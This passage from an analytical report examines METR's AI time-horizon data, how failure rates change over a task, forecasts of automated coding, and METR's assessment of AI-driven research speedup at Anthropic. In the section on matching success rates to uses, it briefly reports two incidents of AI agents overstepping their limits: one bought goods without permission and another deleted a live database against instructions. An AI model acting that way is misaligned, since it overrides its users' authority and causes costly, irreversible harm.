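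People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. About half of the people METR timed succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, that would imply a success rate of about 0.4% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at recovering from errors, but also that the result might come from averaging people of different abilities.

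The model also overestimated GPT-5's 80% horizon, predicting 44 minutes, whereas tdko gives METR's figure as 25 minutes. The margin of error includes both.

### A failure rate that seems to fall

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change as a task goes on. In terms of the 50% horizon, the formula becomes

chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

Setting the shape parameter, k, to 1 gives Ord's half-life model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had lower failure rates overall, but their k was no closer to the human figure.

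Ord accepted this result in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, wrote that agents probably don't have a constant half-life after all. A falling failure rate sounds like good news, and it is for tasks longer than the 50% horizon. But if the 50% horizon stays the same, a failure rate that falls later must start higher, which makes short tasks riskier. These are the results for a 50% horizon of 40 hours:

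| Success rate | Horizon if the failure rate is constant | Horizon if k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 hours | 8 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 2 hours 43 minutes |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 13 seconds |

With k at 0.6, the value Ord considers typical, the 99% horizon is only about two minutes.

These differences amount to years of progress, assuming horizons at every success rate keep doubling at the same pace. With a constant failure rate, the 99% horizon would reach a work week 22 months after the 50% horizon if the doubling time is 3.6 months, or about three and a half years after if it is seven months. With k at 0.7, the delays would be 31 months and about five years, respectively.

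METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate. That evidence is limited, since both horizons come from the same fitted curve. Rabanser and colleagues found modest gains in reliability, which is a reason to doubt METR's expectation.

The estimated horizon at high success rates also depends on which curve is fitted. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic one for 14 AI models, and each fitted seven of them better. The two curves give nearly the same horizons for success rates between 20% and 80%, but Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

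### Do agents become steadier, or do tasks differ?

The failure rate may only appear to fall during a task. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on every task, with a half-life of 10 hours on half of them and 100 hours on the others. It will succeed at 72% of ten-hour tasks and 56% of twenty-hour tasks, so the risk of failure appears to drop from 28% in the first ten hours to 22% in the next ten. The drop occurs because most of the early failures are on the harder tasks, which leaves a larger share of easier ones, and not because the agent has become more reliable.

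Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that differences between tasks can produce exactly the same curve as a falling failure rate. The curve is consistent even with a failure rate that rises during each task.

Repeated attempts can help distinguish these explanations. If tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, an agent that succeeds once will probably succeed again. If they are equally difficult and the failure rate is constant, an agent needs tasks four times shorter to have an even chance of succeeding four times in a row. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which tasks only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter were enough, which suggests that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

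Zhao analyzed repeated attempts in METR's data and found no evidence that failure rates fall during a task. For the five strongest models in the original data, the rates appeared to rise. Most of the ten leading models in the revised data showed the same pattern, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

This analysis assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. To test this, researchers need to run the same task at two lengths and record at fixed checkpoints whether the agent is still on course. Zhao did this with chains of simple arithmetic, using the small open model Qwen3-8B. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop at greater lengths. Much of the difference came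 from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. Neither model was working as an agent, so agents on METR's tasks may behave differently.

How to make agents dependable depends on why they fail. If they fail because some kinds of task are harder for them, an employer can look for the kinds they nearly always complete. If errors build up during a task, it may help to stop halfway, correct the work and continue from there, though someone has to know the correct answer at that point. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct answer to step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, the model's error rate returned to the level of a short task.

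### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon

More data would settle which curve is right, but Thomas Kwa estimates in a January 2026 note for METR that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. METR's whole January 2026 suite had 228 tasks. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row, so even a perfect score would only just establish a 99% success rate.

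Almost all of the tasks would also have to be free of faults. If 2% had broken scoring programs or impossible instructions, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. Distinguishing Hamilton's curve from METR's at very low failure rates would take even more data. Hamilton estimates at least 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

Even 80% horizons are in dispute. Alexander Barry, in tests for METR, found that other reasonable curves could double them for recent models. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones pull down the average. For one leading model, Moss estimated about five minutes, compared with METR's 42. Kwa and Barry replied that METR's curve already reflects this variation,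 because METR fits the curve to the attempts at every task. Barry's model, which also averages over hard and easy tasks, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

### Matching the success rate to the use

Not all useful work needs a 99% success rate. Suppose a person checks everything an agent produces and redoes any failed task from scratch. Delegation then saves time on average if

p > (time to instruct + time to check) / time to do the task by hand

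For an eight-hour task that takes 15 minutes to explain and 15 minutes to check, an agent needs to succeed only about 6% of the time to break even on time. If checking takes six hours, the required success rate rises to 78%. An agent that fails more often than it succeeds may therefore help a programmer who has good automatic tests, but it may not help a lawyer who has to reread every cited case.

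Work that nobody checks needs much higher reliability than 50%. Kwa thinks some tasks are worth automating only at 98% or more, because failures are costly and hard to detect. At 99%, an agent that issues 1,000 refunds a day gets about ten wrong.

Whether ten errors a day are tolerable depends on how much harm they do. Rabanser and colleagues describe two failures from 2025. OpenAI's Operator, asked to find cheap eggs, bought some for $31.43 without permission, and Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to make such changes. A test would count each as one failure. Safety engineers judge how often a system fails separately from how much damage a failure does. In aviation, the target is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Partnership on AI recommends closer monitoring of agents when the stakes are high, their actions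 are hard to reverse or they have access to powerful tools.

An employer should also compare an agent with the person who would otherwise do the work. Barry cites research suggesting that people fail at even trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. The people METR timed completed only about half of the one-hour tasks they tried, though difficulty wasn't always the reason. Few people may be able to meet a demand for 99% reliability on long tasks.

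Someone trying to cause harm may need only one success. If a hacker's agent has a 10% chance of breaking into a system and each attempt is independent, 20 attempts give it an 88% chance of getting in. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 10% horizon would be about 133 hours if the failure rate is constant and 222 hours if k is 0.7. Retrying helps less if the agent can't do the task, and failed attempts may alert the defenders. Even so, agents could become useful to attackers years before employers can safely leave them unsupervised on tasks of the same length, so governments have less time to prepare for misuse than for unattended agents in offices.

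## Will the growth continue, slow or speed up?

The dates forecast so far assume that the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace. That pace depends on what AI companies put into their models, and they can't keep increasing some of those inputs as fast as they have. But AI has also begun to help build new models, which could speed up the doubling.

### What makes the horizon grow

AI companies can make an agent better at long tasks by training the model with more computing power (compute) or giving it more reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. They can also let it use more compute on each task, for example by writing out its reasoning before it acts. Finally, they can improve its tools and scaffold.

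Before 2024, horizons and training compute grew at about the same rate. Horizons doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* cites a finding by Whitfill and colleagues that compute grew three- to fourfold a year. From 2024, horizons grew about tenfold a year, although spending on compute rose no faster than before.

Reinforcement learning is the most likely explanation for the 2024 speedup, which Epoch AI found in both its own index and METR's horizon. The speedup came roughly when companies turned to reinforcement learning and "reasoning models", which write out long chains of thought. Epoch AI tried several curves on the data, and the one that predicted best gave reasoning models a separate trend, with a one-time jump at the start and then progress two to three times as fast as that of other models. Several other curves did nearly as well. Reasoning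 models also use both more reinforcement learning and more compute per task, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

### Why growth might slow

The compute used for reinforcement learning could grow quickly because it started small. Suppose it is 1% of a company's training compute and grows tenfold a year, while total training compute grows 3.5-fold. After four years, reinforcement learning takes two-thirds of the total. From then on, it can grow hardly any faster than total compute, so it no longer speeds up the horizon's growth.

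Those figures are invented, but *METR Time Horizons* argued in early 2026 that the real expansion probably could not last much more than another year. In November, dprkay (2026) guessed in a LessWrong thread, *dprkay's Shortform*, that reinforcement learning's share was already so high that it might never double again.

Extra compute per task has a limit too, because at some point the agent costs more than a person. If the compute an agent needs quadruples whenever its horizon doubles, the cost of each hour of human work it replaces doubles, so $1 an hour becomes $64 after six doublings. Toby Ord thinks extra compute per task has driven most of the recent growth. If he is right, the pace should soon fall back to what it was before 2024.

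Training compute can probably keep growing for longer, but *METR Time Horizons* estimates that growth at the same rate after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. If time horizons went back to growing only as fast as compute, and compute then took twice as long to double, horizons would double about every 14 months.

Early in 2026, a reader of *METR Time Horizons* noticed a possible sign of a slowdown. After OpenAI's o3, 80% horizons had returned to their older, slower trend, while 50% horizons kept climbing steeply. The two had previously risen together, and some METR staff suspected that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures.

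The newer figures are inconclusive. The estimate rose from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February to 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in under ten months. That is 1.7 doublings, or one every five or six months at the slowest. Growth may have begun to slow, but the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain and GPT-6 Astra was tested on a different set of tasks, so the apparent slowdown may not be real.

### Why growth might speed up

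An agent that usually succeeded at tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, since its success rate would never fall to half. Steady doubling can't produce an infinite horizon. A 40-hour horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would reach about 5,000 working years in a little over five years, which is still finite. If such an agent is possible, its horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

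The argument that growth will speed up holds only if agents become more dependable than the people METR timed. About half of those people failed at 90-minute tasks, so an agent exactly as good as they were would have a horizon of 90 minutes. The argument works better if the horizon is defined as the task length at which people start to outperform the agent, because that horizon becomes infinite as soon as the agent outperforms people at every length. Neither version can be used to predict when growth will start to speed up.

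A more practical reason to expect growth to speed up early is that each further increase in task length may require fewer new skills. Someone who can run a three-week project can probably run a three-month one, whereas a day-long job may be too hard for someone who can fix a bug in three minutes.

The effect on forecasts is easy to calculate. If the next doubling takes D months and each one after it takes a fraction s less time than the one before, n doublings take

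D × (1 − (1 − s)^n) / s months.

Even an infinite number of doublings takes only D / s months. These are the dates for an agent that starts at 40 hours in November 2026 and needs 3.6 months for its next doubling:

| Target horizon | Each doubling takes 10% longer | Steady doubling | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work year (2,000 hours) | End of 2028 | Mid-2028 | Early 2028 |
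| 100 work years (200,000 hours) | Mid-2033 | Mid-2030 | Early 2029 |
| Any length | Never | Never | Late 2029 |

A 10% change in either direction shifts the date when the agent reaches the first target by less than a year, and the second by more than four years. It also determines whether the agent ever reaches the third.

### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The AI Futures Project ran into this problem with its forecasting model, which predicts when there will be an "automated coder". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

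The model measures progress in "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The original version related METR's horizons to effective compute. The forecaster chose the horizon an automated coder would need, and the model calculated how much effective compute that would take and when companies would have it, allowing for AI's contribution to research.

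Lifland and colleagues now think this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend will be, and different assumptions can lead to vastly different dates.

In August 2026 they therefore added two other ways to estimate the effective compute an automated coder would need. Their favorite uses the uplift that software engineers at the leading companies get from AI. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extend the growth of uplift minus 1. In a simplified version, if uplift is now U, the amount above 1 doubles every D months, and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of A, the wait is

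D × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1)) months.

Daniel Kokotajlo's best guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an automated coder at an uplift of 20. Counting 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. Raising the final uplift from 20 to 32, the value in the full model, adds less than four months. This small effect is the method's main advantage over horizons, where the choice of endpoint could change the date by years.

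The estimate of current uplift matters more. The forecast date for the automated coder slips to 2030 if uplift is 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, and moves up to September 2027 if it is 4, the average from an Anthropic staff survey. The method replaces a question about the distant future with one about the present, which researchers can at least try to measure.

The other addition was AI companies' revenue, which shows what customers will pay for the models. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. That source of acceleration can't continue once Anthropic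 makes up most of the total.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same forecasters chose the assumptions for each method. After weighing everything, the forecasters gave median dates for an automated coder ranging from November 2027 to January 2030.

### What METR found at Anthropic

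Better evidence about AI's effect on AI research came three months later. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a METR team equal to two and a half full-time staff studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They looked at internal data on benchmarks, compute, hiring and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), they did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

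METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's Capabilities Index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that progress on this index became 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered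 the estimate to 1.4.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speedup, though other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. But *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reported that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

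Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help competitors. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, and it disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic.

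Anthropic had been more modest in public. Brinsa reports that in August the company told the public AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

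### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

Cotra argued the next day that researchers would have to become much more than twice as fast to double the pace of progress. She estimates about ten times as fast, though this depends on several assumptions. She had no part in her METR colleagues' assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

Cotra starts by assuming that AI caused essentially all of the doubling in the rate of progress. She also treats capability as training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add. If compute contributes growth c and algorithms contribute a, progress goes from c + a to 2(c + a). Compute still contributes only c, so algorithms must now contribute c + 2a, which is 2 + c/a times as much as before. If the two used to contribute equally, the rate of algorithmic progress has tripled. If compute contributed half as much as algorithms,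 that rate is 2.5 times what it was. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The next assumption concerns how researchers find better algorithms. They need time to think and write code, but also compute for experiments. Cotra uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, with equal weight on each:

research output = √(labor × experiment compute).

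If experiment compute grows no faster than it would have anyway, doubling output takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Finally, Cotra assumes that ideas get harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. She thinks the necessary speedup might be around tenfold after several months, equivalent to giving each researcher ten days of work for every calendar day. That would help much more than having ten times as many researchers, who would have to coordinate with one another.

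Her result is sensitive to the starting figure and to the weight on labor. The table repeats the calculation up to the last step, assuming that compute and algorithms used to contribute equally:

| Speedup in overall progress from AI | Labor speedup needed if labor has 70% of the weight | Labor speedup needed if labor has 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 1.7 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 9 |
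| 3 | 10 | 25 |

METR's own range for the speedup therefore allows anything from a doubling of research labor to a 25-fold increase.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of about 12, close to her estimate. But that figure comes from informal Slack polls, which METR gave limited weight because people had answered without much thought. Earlier self-reports had also drawn skepticism. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered it very unlikely that AI was then as useful as making employees four times faster at everything.

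Kwa (2026) tried to work from behavior instead. Anthropic's contributors were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that, if the code was as good and concise as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

A tenfold speedup is also doubtful because of the work AI doesn't accelerate. If people still do a fifth of the work at their old speed, research can go at most five times faster, even if AI finishes the rest instantly. For a tenfold speedup, at most a tenth of the work could remain at the old speed, unless AI also improved the quality of the research. It would be surprising if the share were that small when AI still can't make major contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. A speedup of perhaps three to six times fits METR's findings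 better.

### Is AI really the cause?

After METR's assessment came out, the writer nostalgebraist offered another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models also sped up once, by a similar amount, but not until late 2025. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, since agents weren't good enough in 2024, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

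This would also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies. METR suggests instead that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR accepts that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, but thinks AI is responsible for most of the speedup now. Its reasons are redacted, so readers have to decide how far to trust its judgment.

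Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation.

Much of the gain may also have been a one-time jump. A jump worth a year of progress puts a company one year ahead permanently, whereas doubling the pace puts it another year ahead every year. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Claude Mythos, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before, matched the data quite well. With so few models and such wide margins of error, the apparent pattern might even be noise.

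Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that a jump alone can't explain the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models. Including those models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay agrees that a jump isn't the full explanation, and thinks progress may have been about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached double speed only recently.

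METR's time horizons provide a rough check. If the index rises steadily, the horizon should double at regular intervals, so progress at twice the pace should halve the doubling time. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 3.7 months, reaching 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025. At that rate, it would have reached 42 hours by October 2026. At twice the pace, it would have reached about 330 hours, or more than 170 hours if Opus 4.5's horizon was at the bottom of METR's interval.

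The best horizon METR published in November was around 40 hours, so the chart shows no sign of a doubled pace. The chart doesn't rule out a doubled pace at Anthropic, because it omits the company's most capable unreleased models and the lengths of most new tasks are estimates. Errors in those estimates could hide a 1.4-fold speedup, which would give a horizon of about 95 hours. The check suggests that AI in general had not sped up as much as Anthropic's index had.

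The index has its own limitations. It covers only work that a program or another model can grade, Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming saturated, and training aimed at benchmarks may have raised the scores. But METR has other evidence too. Brinsa notes that figures for a separate indicator in Anthropic's private August report implied a speedup of 1.97.

### Could the speedup feed on itself?

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, extending it leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) were also alarmed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

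They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They tried several methods for the first date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
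|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgment about what to try next | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speedup Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to research of each point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

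These methods share most of their evidence, which comes from METR's assessment or from Anthropic's data and staff surveys. If Anthropic's speedup was mostly a late gain from reinforcement learning, nearly all the dates are therefore too early. The last method also relies on a small minority of simulations from a model that had just been badly wrong, for reasons Lifland and colleagues haven't worked out. When they also required the simulations to match a speedup of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date became later.

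Arvind Narayanan expects automation to have less effect on progress. In September, before METR's assessment, he argued that AI would take over any research task people understand well enough to specify, but that people would still do the harder-to-define work between those tasks. This remaining work would limit the pace of the whole process. He cites software as a precedent, since many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release products only moderately faster. METR's findings weaken this objection somewhat, because METR measured improvement in the models rather than the number of tasks automated. They don't refute it, since people at Anthropic still do the most important work.

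Progress can keep accelerating without extra compute only if each improvement in AI leads to a larger one. Suppose better AI makes research 10% more effective, and each gain leads to another 80% as large. The gains shrink to 8%, then 6.4%, and add up to about 50%. If each gain is instead 120% as large as the last, the gains keep growing until something else limits them.

Tom Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) considers where this feedback loop might break. The strongest evidence is that better models add research labor, since a moderate improvement in Anthropic's models seems to have added a great deal of it. There is less evidence that extra labor will keep producing extra progress. Anthropic's apparent doubling counts against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would block any speedup, but the shortage could still appear later. Some better algorithms may also become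 apparent only in larger training runs, which more research labor cannot replace.

Davidson concludes that the loop could still either speed up or fade, but that the evidence for AI soon automating its own research is much stronger. Even if the loop fades, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, and doubts that society could cope with that pace.

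## Do gains on checkable software tasks carry over to other work?

A general-purpose agent would have to handle accounts, contracts and lesson plans as well as code. METR's trend could be a poor guide to such work because agents are less capable at it than at software, or because they are improving at it more slowly. Lower capability alone would delay general-purpose agents by a fixed time, but slower improvement would make the delay longer every year. If the length of tasks agents can complete doubled every 3.6 months in software and every seven months in another field, the ratio between the two lengths would roughly triple each year.

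### Levels differ widely between fields

In 2025, METR compared fields and found that horizons were growing exponentially at similar rates but differed greatly in length. Horizons for visual computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Computer use therefore lagged software by 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which is 19 to 24 months at the recent pace and three to four years at the older one. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold gap would be a lag of three years at the recent pace and almost six at the older one.

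Agents have since become better at using computers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, down from 75. The scores can't be converted into horizons without knowing how long the tasks take people, so it's unclear how much of the 2025 gap remains.

Cybersecurity results are weaker evidence about carry-over, because METR's suite already includes cybersecurity tasks and a program can often check whether an attack worked. Mathematics is also easy to check, but a model can rank differently there than in software. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee splits Epoch AI's Capabilities Index by subject. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed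 Fable by 164 to 167 in software engineering. The differences are small, but they show that a software score is an imperfect guide to a model's other abilities.

### Messy tasks and human judges

Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks in METR's original suite for messiness, which allows a comparison within software. They counted 16 features, including changing conditions, mistakes with serious consequences, limited resources, instructions that leave out the criteria for judging the result, and having no way to check one's own work.

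Models did worse on the messier half of the tasks, where no model of early 2025 had a success rate above 30%, but they had been improving at about the same rate on both halves. Even the messiest of these tasks, though, were tidier than much real work, and a program could score them all. Understanding AI, a newsletter, points out that most AI benchmarks have the same limitation.

METR later found that agents performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. This could be because automatic tests can confirm that a new function returns the right values but may miss flaws that would lead the person responsible for the project to send the work back. For example, the agent may have copied code that already existed elsewhere or left the next programmer no explanation.

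So some of the gap lies within software. An employer who uses agents to write code, the work they are best at, still can't assume they will do as well as METR's horizons suggest. But this kind of drop is in the level of performance. To find out whether performance also grows more slowly, people would have to judge the work of several generations of models by the same standard.

### What workers thought of AI's answers

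Researchers disagree about which tasks a broader test should contain. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields where the researchers expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, law and finance. They think choosing fields by their share of the economy is a mistake. Their approach makes sense for comparing the best models, but a general-purpose agent would have to do most kinds of computer-based work, including the kinds Kan and colleagues left out.

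The broadest evidence on ordinary work comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They used GPT-4 to pick out tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of what each occupation involves, where a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%. They wrote examples of 6,648 of these tasks and had five models from a pool of 41 answer each example.

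People with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would judge them. A 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without edits, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better. Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

Computing did not stand out:

| Job family | Answers usable without edits | Average time the task takes a person |
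|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 3.8 hours |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |

The high score for repair work covers only tasks that a written answer can help with. The computing tasks were also the longest in the table, and the models could not run code, which is one of an agent's main advantages in software. Still, the results show that language models are useful to many people besides programmers. Newer models also improved by similar amounts in most job families.

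Task length affected success much less in the workers' ratings than in METR's data. Based on the ratings, a model that succeeds on 60% of tasks of one length is predicted to succeed on 53% of tasks ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's original data and found a slope four times as steep, which would lower the success rate from 60% to 34% for the same increase in length.

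They call the steep pattern a "crashing wave", because a slightly better model can suddenly do tasks that were just out of reach. The flat pattern is a "rising tide", in which a better model does a little better at everything. A rising tide is partly good news for governments, since workers would see the change coming over several years, but they would have fewer kinds of text-based work to move into.

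They checked several explanations for the difference. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed the slope of its curve, and fitting each model separately didn't make their own curves much steeper. Errors in the workers' estimates of task length would flatten those curves, but a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference. They think the most likely reason is that METR's tasks have definite right answers and most office work doesn't.

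### Is growth slower on ordinary tasks?

The curve is so flat that time horizons are almost meaningless for this kind of work. By the third quarter of 2025, the best models' answers to 1.5-hour tasks were usable about 70% of the time. Extending the curve to 50% success gives a horizon of about 2,000 hours, a full work year and far beyond the tasks in the survey. Yet the horizon for 80% success never exceeded about five minutes.

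It also complicates the finding that looks best for supporters of METR's trend. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the task length models could handle at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's trend. Their model is

log-odds of success = a + d × m − s × log₁₀(t)

where m is a model's release date in months, t is the task's length, d is the monthly improvement and s is the steepness of the curve. Doubling t costs 0.301 × s in log-odds, so the doubling time is 0.301 × s / d. The flatter the curve, the shorter the doubling time, even if success rates are rising no faster. With a slope as steep as the one in METR's data, the same monthly improvement would give a doubling time of 10.8 months.

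Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. By that measure, progress looks slower on ordinary tasks than on METR's, where horizons doubled every 109 days from 2024 on, though the comparison is rough. The curve may be flat because people rate the same answer differently. In that case, the inconsistent ratings would also hide some of the improvement over time, and 2.7 months might be about right. But if length has little to do with the difficulty of this work, 10.8 months is the fairer figure.

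If success rates keep improving at the same pace, models will complete most of the tasks to the minimum standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. Mertens and colleagues regard this as a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. The projection also covers only tasks where the prompt contained all the information the model needed, so nobody had to find a missing file or ask a colleague what the client wanted. Answers were limited to 700 words, which may be all a manager needs from an hour's work but seems unlikely to replace everything a person produces in a week.

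### METR's tests of judgment

An agent in a job has to decide what is worth doing as well as do it. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. On a separate, more open-ended research task, the same model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate the work of leading research projects that last several weeks.

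METR's later evaluations included more tests of this kind. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. By late September, METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but only "on verifiable tasks". It based this judgment mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic, which could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved it. METR was uncertain, but thought even this model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

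In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues at METR put more weight on judgment. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing an evaluation means choosing an ability worth measuring, finding a task that reveals it, and foreseeing how a model could score well without having the ability. No program can grade such a design, and a weakness may not show until someone has spent weeks using the evaluation.

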